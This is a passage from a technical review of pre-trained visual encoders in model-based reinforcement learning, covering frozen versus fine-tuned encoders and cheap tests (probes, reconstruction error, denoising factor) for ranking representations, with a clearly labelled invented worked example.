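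To find out what the frozen encoders lacked, they measured each world model's prediction errors on a pendulum swing-up task. Across the encoders, larger errors in predicted rewards were correlated with lower returns (−0.66), while errors in predicting the next latent were only weakly correlated with returns (−0.22). They conclude that the frozen latents may lack information needed to predict rewards. This explanation can't fully account for every task, since DreamerV2 played Atari games about equally well without reward gradients in its encoder. The measurements also come from a single task, and one encoder with low reward errors still led to poor returns.

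Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that those tests had been too mild. The agents had trained on 80% of the colours and sizes and were tested on the other 20%, so they had already seen colour and size vary. Jones and colleagues added kinds of change that never occurred in training. They used DreamerV3 with CLIP, DINOv2 or its usual encoder, and trained each version three times on two tasks.

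In the first task, a robot arm picks up household objects. With unfamiliar objects in new positions, agents with pre-trained encoders did worse than standard DreamerV3, in line with the earlier study. But when the table changed from light to dark wood, standard DreamerV3 did worse than an agent acting at random, while several agents with pre-trained encoders still performed well.

In the second task, highway driving, the agents trained in clear weather. Standard DreamerV3 lost 79% of its return in mild bad weather and 87% in severe conditions such as fog at night. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the losses were 6% and 33%. Frozen CLIP performed much worse even in clear weather, perhaps because its latents represent the image as a whole and contain little information about where things are.

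Pre-training did not speed up learning in either task, even when the pre-trained encoders were allowed to change. Freezing therefore can't fully explain why the earlier, frozen encoders didn't speed up learning. Jones and colleagues suggest that DreamerV3's small convolutional encoder learns useful features very quickly.

### Fine-tuning some of the layers

A pre-trained encoder can be frozen or fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on a new task. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (Arnold and Sha, 2023) shows that a frozen encoder can fail even when it has all the necessary information. In the paper's simplest game, a block moves right and has to jump when it is exactly 14 pixels from an obstacle. Arnold and Sha trained an encoder on 70 versions of the game, with the obstacle in different places, and transferred it to 70 others. With the encoder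 frozen, the agent did worse than one trained from scratch, although a linear probe could read the correct action from the frozen latents every time.

The problem was how the latents were arranged. A policy learns more easily when images that require the same action have similar latents. For each image, Arnold and Sha found the five most similar latents and checked how many came from images that required the same action. The share was 91.4% with the frozen encoder and 98.75% after fine-tuning.

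Fine-tuning every layer also has problems. In a navigation task set in photorealistic houses, an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet worked well when frozen, and full fine-tuning brought no clear gain. The best learning rate for the encoder was the smallest one tested, one millionth, which left the encoder almost unchanged. Gradients from reinforcement learning may be too noisy to improve a pre-trained encoder and may destroy useful features in its early layers.

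A compromise is to freeze the early layers, which detect features useful for many tasks, and fine-tune the later ones. To choose which layers to freeze, Arnold and Sha measured how well a linear model could predict action values from each layer, before and after full fine-tuning. Layers that fine-tuning had not improved could stay frozen. In the jumping game these were all the convolutional layers, and in a walking task they were the first two of four. Partial freezing did not slow learning in these tasks, and it raised performance substantially in the house navigation tasks. But the designer has to fine-tune the whole encoder once to find out which layers to freeze.

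They improved the results further with an extra loss for the layers that still learn. It takes two altered versions of an image, with latents $z_1$ and $z_2$, passes the second through a small network $g$, and penalises any difference between the resulting action probabilities:

$$L = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\operatorname{sg}(\pi(\cdot|z_1))\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot|g(z_2))\big)$$

The full version adds the same term with the two images swapped. Losses that compare the latents directly tend to give similar latents to images that look alike. In the jumping game, that would make it harder to distinguish a block 15 pixels from the obstacle, which should keep moving, from one 14 pixels away, which should jump. Comparing action probabilities instead lets the encoder represent the two positions differently.

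Jones and colleagues tested partial fine-tuning in DreamerV3 by training only the last quarter of each pre-trained encoder's layers, at a tenth of the normal learning rate. Under the most severe visual changes, partial fine-tuning gave the highest average return in three of four combinations of encoder and task. The exception was DINOv2 in the driving task, where the frozen version did best. With partial fine-tuning, DINOv2 lost 28% of its return when the table's texture changed.

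Full fine-tuning gave better returns than freezing under the training conditions, but the fully fine-tuned agents failed with the new table and in severe weather. They had the same architecture as the frozen versions, so the frozen encoders' robustness must come from pre-training. After full fine-tuning, a simple classifier could no longer recognise ImageNet objects well from the latents, so the encoders had lost much of what they learned in pre-training. In the table task, the fully fine-tuned CLIP encoder responded to large areas of the tabletop as well as to the object. When the texture changed, the robot tended to turn its camera away from the table.

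## How to test whether a representation is good for control

The most direct test of an encoder is to train a policy on its latents and measure the return. A single run can take many hours, and returns vary so much between runs that a fair comparison needs several. Researchers therefore use cheaper tests to weed out poor encoders first. A cheap test is useful only if it ranks encoders in roughly the same order as return does, and Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. Rank $n$ encoders once by the test and once by return, from best to worst, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of encoder $i$. The correlation is

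$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error measures how closely a decoder can reproduce the image from the latent. It takes almost no extra work to compute for an autoencoder, and it can be measured for any other encoder by training a decoder on the frozen latents. However, the error can be low even if the reconstruction leaves out a small object that matters for the task, such as a ball, and two latents with the same error can differ greatly in how easily a policy learns from them. Similarly, in World-in-World, the visual quality of video models did not reliably track the success of agents that planned with them.

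In *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari*, Tupper and Neshatian (2020) compared what autoencoders reconstruct with what a small network can predict from their latents. They trained a plain autoencoder and two variational ones, the second with a stronger regularisation term, on 110,000 images from each of four games. The latents had between 10 and 100 dimensions. They took the true values from the game's memory, using an existing tool that identifies which of its 128 bytes hold the positions, scores and clocks shown on screen.

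In Boxing, every autoencoder reconstructed both boxers in the right places, but networks that predicted the boxers' positions from the latents explained at most about 60% of the variance. In Pong, the plain autoencoder still reconstructed the ball fairly clearly from only 10 latent numbers, although the accuracy of predicting its position from them had fallen steeply. A poor reconstruction could also be misleading, since the two variational autoencoders reconstructed the clock and scores in Boxing equally badly, yet one model's latent encoded them far better than the other's.

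A decoder that puts the boxers in the right places must get their positions from the latent. Tupper and Neshatian suggest that the latent encoded the positions in a form too compressed for their small networks to extract. They did not train policies on these latents, so the study does not show whether a policy would have had the same difficulty.

### Probes for the true state

A state probe predicts true quantities, such as the ball's column, from frozen latents. Fitting one takes minutes, but it requires the true state, which is usually available only in a simulator or a game's memory.

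A probe's score depends on its design. Earlier Atari probes treated the value of each byte of memory as one of 256 unrelated classes, so an error of one pixel in the ball's position counted as much as an error of 100 pixels. Tupper and Neshatian predicted positions as numbers instead. They also gave each probe a hidden layer, because a policy network can use information that a linear model cannot read. But a probe is trained on the correct answer for every image, whereas a policy must learn from rewards, so a powerful probe can extract information that a policy may fail to learn to use. It therefore helps to fit both linear and non-linear probes. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the representation contains the information, but not in a form that a linear model can read.

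A probe score also needs a baseline. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits a control probe on shuffled targets, which have no real connection to the input, and expresses every other probe's error as a percentage of the control's. A probe with an error of 100% therefore extracts nothing useful from the latent.

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) tests whether state probes predict how fast an agent learns. It turns the classic eight-tile sliding puzzle into a visual task in which each tile shows a piece of a photograph and the agent has to restore the picture. Each training run draws a fixed pool of photographs, and each round uses one of them. A larger pool makes the images more varied without changing the rules, the moves or the rewards.

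After training, they froze each agent's encoder and fitted a linear probe to predict the tiles' positions. The table gives results for a pool of five photographs, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the success rate on altered versions of the training photographs, for example with inverted or shuffled colours.

| Agent | Probe accuracy | Steps to 80% success (millions) | Success on altered photographs |
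|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with augmentation | 98.66% | 0.4 | 42% |
| SAC | 97.63% | 0.9 | 58% |
| PPO | 96.42% | 7.8 | 53% |
| SAC with autoencoder | 95.52% | 1.0 | 64% |
| SAC with variational autoencoder | 78.21% | 5.3 | 30% |

SAC stands for soft actor-critic, and augmentation means training on photographs with randomly changed colours. Among the SAC agents in the table, the one with the variational autoencoder had by far the lowest probe accuracy and took more than 12 times as many steps as the one with augmentation. Its accuracy is worse than it looks, because even an agent that failed to learn the puzzle with 50 photographs scored 55.5%.

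Over all agents and pool sizes, probe accuracy and the number of steps had a correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation comes from the pool size, since more photographs lower probe accuracy and slow learning. With the pool fixed at five, the rank correlation between accuracy and learning speed was about 0.7 among the eight SAC agents. Adding the three PPO agents lowered it below 0.4, because they had accurate probes but learned slowly. State probes therefore compare encoders more reliably when the learning algorithm is the same. The encoders also learned together with their policies, so high accuracy may partly result from successful learning.

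In some of the puzzle results, reconstruction made little difference or helped. The plain autoencoder did about as well as SAC alone. When the puzzle used a single photograph, DreamerV3 needed 0.4 million steps with its image loss and 1.1 million without it.

### Equal probe scores, unequal success

A probe can show that a representation contains information, but not whether a policy or planner will use it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of LeWorldModel that differed in their additional training losses, using the block-pushing task Push-T. The share of variance explained by linear probes for the state and actions differed by at most 0.03 between versions, but planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

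The planner in these experiments chooses actions by latent distance to the goal, so Wang and colleagues test whether that distance ranks action sequences correctly. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they sample 64 action sequences and rank them once by predicted latent distance to the goal and again by true distance after running the actions in the simulator. They call the average correlation between the two rankings Plan-Real Spearman.

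| Version | Plan-Real Spearman | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against collapse | 0.03 | 2.0% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With inverse dynamics | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With inverse dynamics and goal-action prediction | 0.41 | 92.7% |

Goal-action prediction means predicting a recorded action from the current latent and the latent of a later goal. The test detected collapse and the benefit of inverse dynamics, but did not detect the large gain from the final addition. This may be partly because the test uses random action sequences, while a planner soon concentrates on good ones, and ranking good sequences is a different problem. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate the correlation at later stages of the search.

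The error in predicting the next latent can't replace these tests either. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) found that this error was uncorrelated with planning success on two tasks.

Sometimes the property a test measures has little effect on performance. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) starts with a goal representation that encodes exact distances in a maze and corrupts it step by step. The quality score fell across almost its whole range, but performance showed no statistically detectable change. Changing how the agent's current state was represented changed the success rate by about 30 to 50 percentage points, and even a fixed random code for the state more than doubled it. Researchers therefore need to check a quality score against return before using it to choose an encoder.

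### Probes for reward and for an expert's action

Probes for reward and action need only recordings with rewards or with a skilled player's actions, not the true state. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such probes rank encoders in the same order as return does. The encoders, pretrained by latent self-prediction on nine Atari games, differed in loss, dynamics predictor and network size.

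The reward probe is a linear classifier that uses a frozen latent to predict whether a reward occurs in that state. It trains on frames from near-random play. Only 1.5% to 13.2% of these frames have a reward, so accuracy would be misleading because a probe that always predicts "no reward" would usually be right. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining the share of predicted rewards that are real with the share of real rewards that the probe finds. The action probe predicts which action a fully trained DQN agent took, using frames from that agent's play.

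To measure return, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on each frozen encoder for 100,000 steps, ten times per game. Each run took 8 to 12 hours on one graphics card, while each probe took about 10 minutes. Measuring one encoder's return on all nine games therefore took 720 to 1,080 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for the reward probe.

In this paper's results, the reward probe is clearly a better guide to return than the action probe. Across all nine encoders in the results table, the reward probe's rank correlation with return is 0.93 using the average of the middle half of runs for each game, and 0.92 using the median game. The action probe's correlations are 0.53 and 0.63. The paper reports 0.39 and 0.57 for the action probe, which match a calculation with only the seven encoders described in its text.

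The experiment by Lee and colleagues on 26 Atari games provides a check by a different group. They applied both probes to 11 pretraining methods before training policies on the frozen encoders. Their published scores give these rank correlations with return:

| Experiment | Encoders | Games | Reward probe | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Lee and colleagues | 11 | 26 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

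The variational autoencoder ranked tenth of the 11 by reward probe and ninth by return, so the probe would have placed it about right. The agreement is strong evidence for using the reward probe in Atari games, but both groups used the same source of recordings and similar policy training. The agreement may not hold for robots or for latents that a planner compares by distance.

The correlation also holds better for averages than for single games. In the first experiment, it was statistically significant at the 1% level in only three of the nine games. On four games, Zhang and colleagues also compared the reward probe with probes for the variables in the game's memory. The reward probe's correlation with return was 0.78, compared with 0.53 for the memory probes, perhaps because many variables in memory matter little for the score.

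A reward probe can be misleading when rewards come late. In the ball game, the only reward comes when the ball reaches the bottom, so a latent that encoded only whether the ball was touching the paddle would pass, even though a policy could not use it to steer the paddle. The probe also cannot distinguish between encoders if rewarded states look so distinctive that even an untrained encoder is good enough, and it requires recorded rewards.

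Expert recordings create a different problem because they omit states that a beginner visits. A skilled player in the ball game soon moves the paddle under the ball and keeps it there, so the two are in the same column in most recorded frames. A probe can then predict the ball's column from a latent that stores only the paddle's. A beginner's paddle is often far from the ball, and in those states the same latent is not enough to determine which way to move. Zhang and colleagues repeated the reward probe on expert frames and got the same rank correlation, so the problem did not affect that ranking. Testing on recordings from both weak and strong players is still an easy precaution.

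### Sensitivity to distractors

None of these probes penalises a latent for storing irrelevant detail. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, measure this with what they call the denoising factor. They take an observation that the policy encounters and have the simulator redraw the same state with a different distractor, such as another frame of a background video. The average latent distance between such pairs is the positive score, $\text{Pos}$. The average distance between two observations chosen at random is the negative score, $\text{Neg}$. The denoising factor is

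$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

Suppose a film of leaves plays behind the ball game. If changing the film frame moves the latent by 1 on average, and the latents of random pairs of observations are 4 apart on average, the factor is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. A latent that ignores the leaves scores 1, and one that stores only the leaves scores about 0. But a latent that stores only the paddle's column also scores 1, although it contains no information about the ball. The factor measures how well an encoder discards distractors, so testing what the encoder keeps also requires a state or reward probe.

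Calculating the factor is quick, but it requires a simulator that can redraw a state. The result also depends on which states the policy visits, so comparing encoders from different agents can mislead. Luo and colleagues use isolated metric estimation to make the comparison fairer. A soft actor-critic agent collects data with its own encoder, and a second encoder learns from the same data using only the loss under test. The second encoder therefore does not influence the agent's behaviour, and no other loss can improve its latents.

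They used this method to find out why agents trained with behavioural metrics, such as bisimulation metrics, had done well in earlier work. Those agents usually combine the metric loss with other components, such as latent self-prediction. The researchers compared five of them with two agents that have no metric loss, plain soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, on 20 control tasks with noisy sensor readings and 14 with images.

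SimSR performed best on the sensor tasks, largely because it used self-prediction and normalised its latents. Luo and colleagues then tested DeepMDP with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each latent to a common mean and spread. This raised DeepMDP's average return on six selected sensor tasks from 364 to 790, compared with 776 for SimSR. Used alone, the metric losses filtered out some noise, but less than self-prediction alone did. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not raise the denoising factor.

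Much of the earlier gain credited to behavioural metrics therefore seems to have come from self-prediction and normalisation. The isolated tests covered only the six sensor tasks, so they provide less evidence about image-based tasks.

The choice of distractor also affects what such a test can show. Grey background videos, common in earlier studies of these metrics, were barely harder than plain backgrounds for soft actor-critic and DeepMDP. Random noise at every background pixel was the hardest condition. A researcher who tests only with grey videos may conclude that an encoder is robust when almost any encoder would have passed.

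### Training a policy on the frozen encoder

Training a new policy on frozen latents tests whether the information is present and usable. Stooke and colleagues used this test to compare Augmented Temporal Contrast with other objectives. The policy has to be new because, as LatentQuant showed, an old policy can fail on retrained latents simply because it learned a different code. It also helps to record how many steps the policy needs to reach a given return, since two encoders may reach the same final return after very different amounts of training.

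An agent's score depends on the learning algorithm as well as the encoder. Lee and colleagues kept the pretraining method fixed and varied only the training that followed. The agent scored 0.451 with a frozen encoder but 0.366 when policy training could also change the encoder. The score rose to 0.601 when they also reset the policy's weights at regular intervals, which stops the policy from fitting its earliest experience too closely. These differences are larger than those between many pretraining methods. For the same reason, Tupper and Neshatian warn that the choice of algorithm can bias a comparison of encoders.

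Chance also affects test results. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, ten runs on each of 26 games were not enough to tell whether the variational autoencoder or CURL was better. The 95% confidence interval for the score was 0.236 to 0.301 with the autoencoder and 0.222 to 0.273 with CURL. In the sliding puzzle with one photograph, one SAC variant took an average of 0.98 ± 0.88 million steps.

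The choice of average can also change which method ranks first. Of the 11 methods, BarlowBalance had the highest mean score but ranked seventh by the average of the middle half of scores. Very high scores on a few games raised its mean, including one at 6.7 times the human level.

A frozen-encoder score also needs to be compared with the scores of an agent trained end to end and an agent that uses an untrained encoder. Raffin and colleagues found that an untrained encoder was good enough for some of their robot tasks.

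### Changed visuals and new rewards

An encoder that supports a good policy in training may fail when the scene changes. To test this, researchers keep the encoder and policy fixed, change the lighting, colours or background, and measure how far the return falls. Once the policy exists, this takes only a few test episodes per change. Echchahed and Castro describe good generalisation as a small gap between training and test returns. But an agent that fails in both has no gap, so researchers need to report both returns.

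In the sliding puzzle, the agent with augmentation learned fastest with five photographs but solved only 42% of puzzles with altered photographs, compared with 64% for the agent with a plain autoencoder. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain, but fast learning did not guarantee robustness. On entirely new photographs, all the agents that de Oliveira and colleagues tested had success rates close to zero, even after training on up to 100 photographs. This result reveals a weakness the agents share but cannot rank their encoders, so it helps to test changes of several sizes.

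Variety during training also affects the result. Luo and colleagues found that all seven agents coped poorly with new still backgrounds after training with only one. Training with videos, which vary from frame to frame, helped the agents handle new backgrounds, especially in grey. In robot planning, *Comparing Reconstruction- and Contrastive-based Models for Visual Task Planning* (2021) found that contrastive models with some built-in knowledge of the task outperformed reconstruction when lighting and camera angles varied.

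Testing new rewards takes more compute because a new policy must be trained on the frozen encoder for each reward. The result depends largely on which rewards are chosen, since an encoder trained on walking may pass a test on running but fail one on picking up objects.

### Choosing among five encoders: an invented example

The numbers in this table are invented to show how two tests that take little compute can lead to different choices of encoder. Reconstruction error is the squared error per image, the reward probe is scored by F1, and return is the average over several policies trained on each frozen encoder. The rank in each column is in brackets, where 1 is best.

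| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Reward probe | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (1) | 0.45 (4) | 340 (4) |
| B | 9 (2) | 0.52 (3) | 460 (3) |
| C | 14 (3) | 0.66 (2) | 810 (1) |
| D | 20 (4) | 0.71 (1) | 780 (2) |
| E | 31 (5) | 0.38 (5) | 190 (5) |

For reconstruction error, the differences in rank from A to E are −3, −1, 2, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 18, so

$$\rho_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{5 \times 24} = 0.1$$

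For the reward probe, the differences are 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the squares add up to 2:

$$\rho_{\text{reward}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

A designer who picks the encoder with the lowest reconstruction error gets A, with a return of 340. Picking by the reward probe gives D, with a return of 780. C is the best encoder but ranks first on neither test. A designer would find it by training policies on the probe's top two encoders. E is the worst encoder and also ranks last on reconstruction error, which could happen if it had partly collapsed.

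Five encoders are too few to establish that a test works in general. A probe that ranked them at random would still reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders).

### An order of tests

A practitioner with several candidate encoders can run the tests in this order and drop weak candidates along the way:

1. Decode some latents and look for missing objects, and check that the latents vary between observations. Use this to find faults, not to rank encoders.
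2. Probe for the quantities the task depends on, with a linear and a small non-linear probe, on recordings from both weak and strong policies.
3. Fit a reward probe if the recordings contain enough rewards, and keep the best two or three encoders. If a planner will use latent distance, rank sampled action sequences by latent and true distance instead.
4. If the real scenes will contain distractors, redraw the same states with different ones and measure how far the latents move.
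5. Train new policies on the remaining frozen encoders with the algorithm intended for the final system. Use at least five runs each, and include an untrained encoder and end-to-end training for comparison.
6. Test the best one or two with the visual changes and rewards expected in use.
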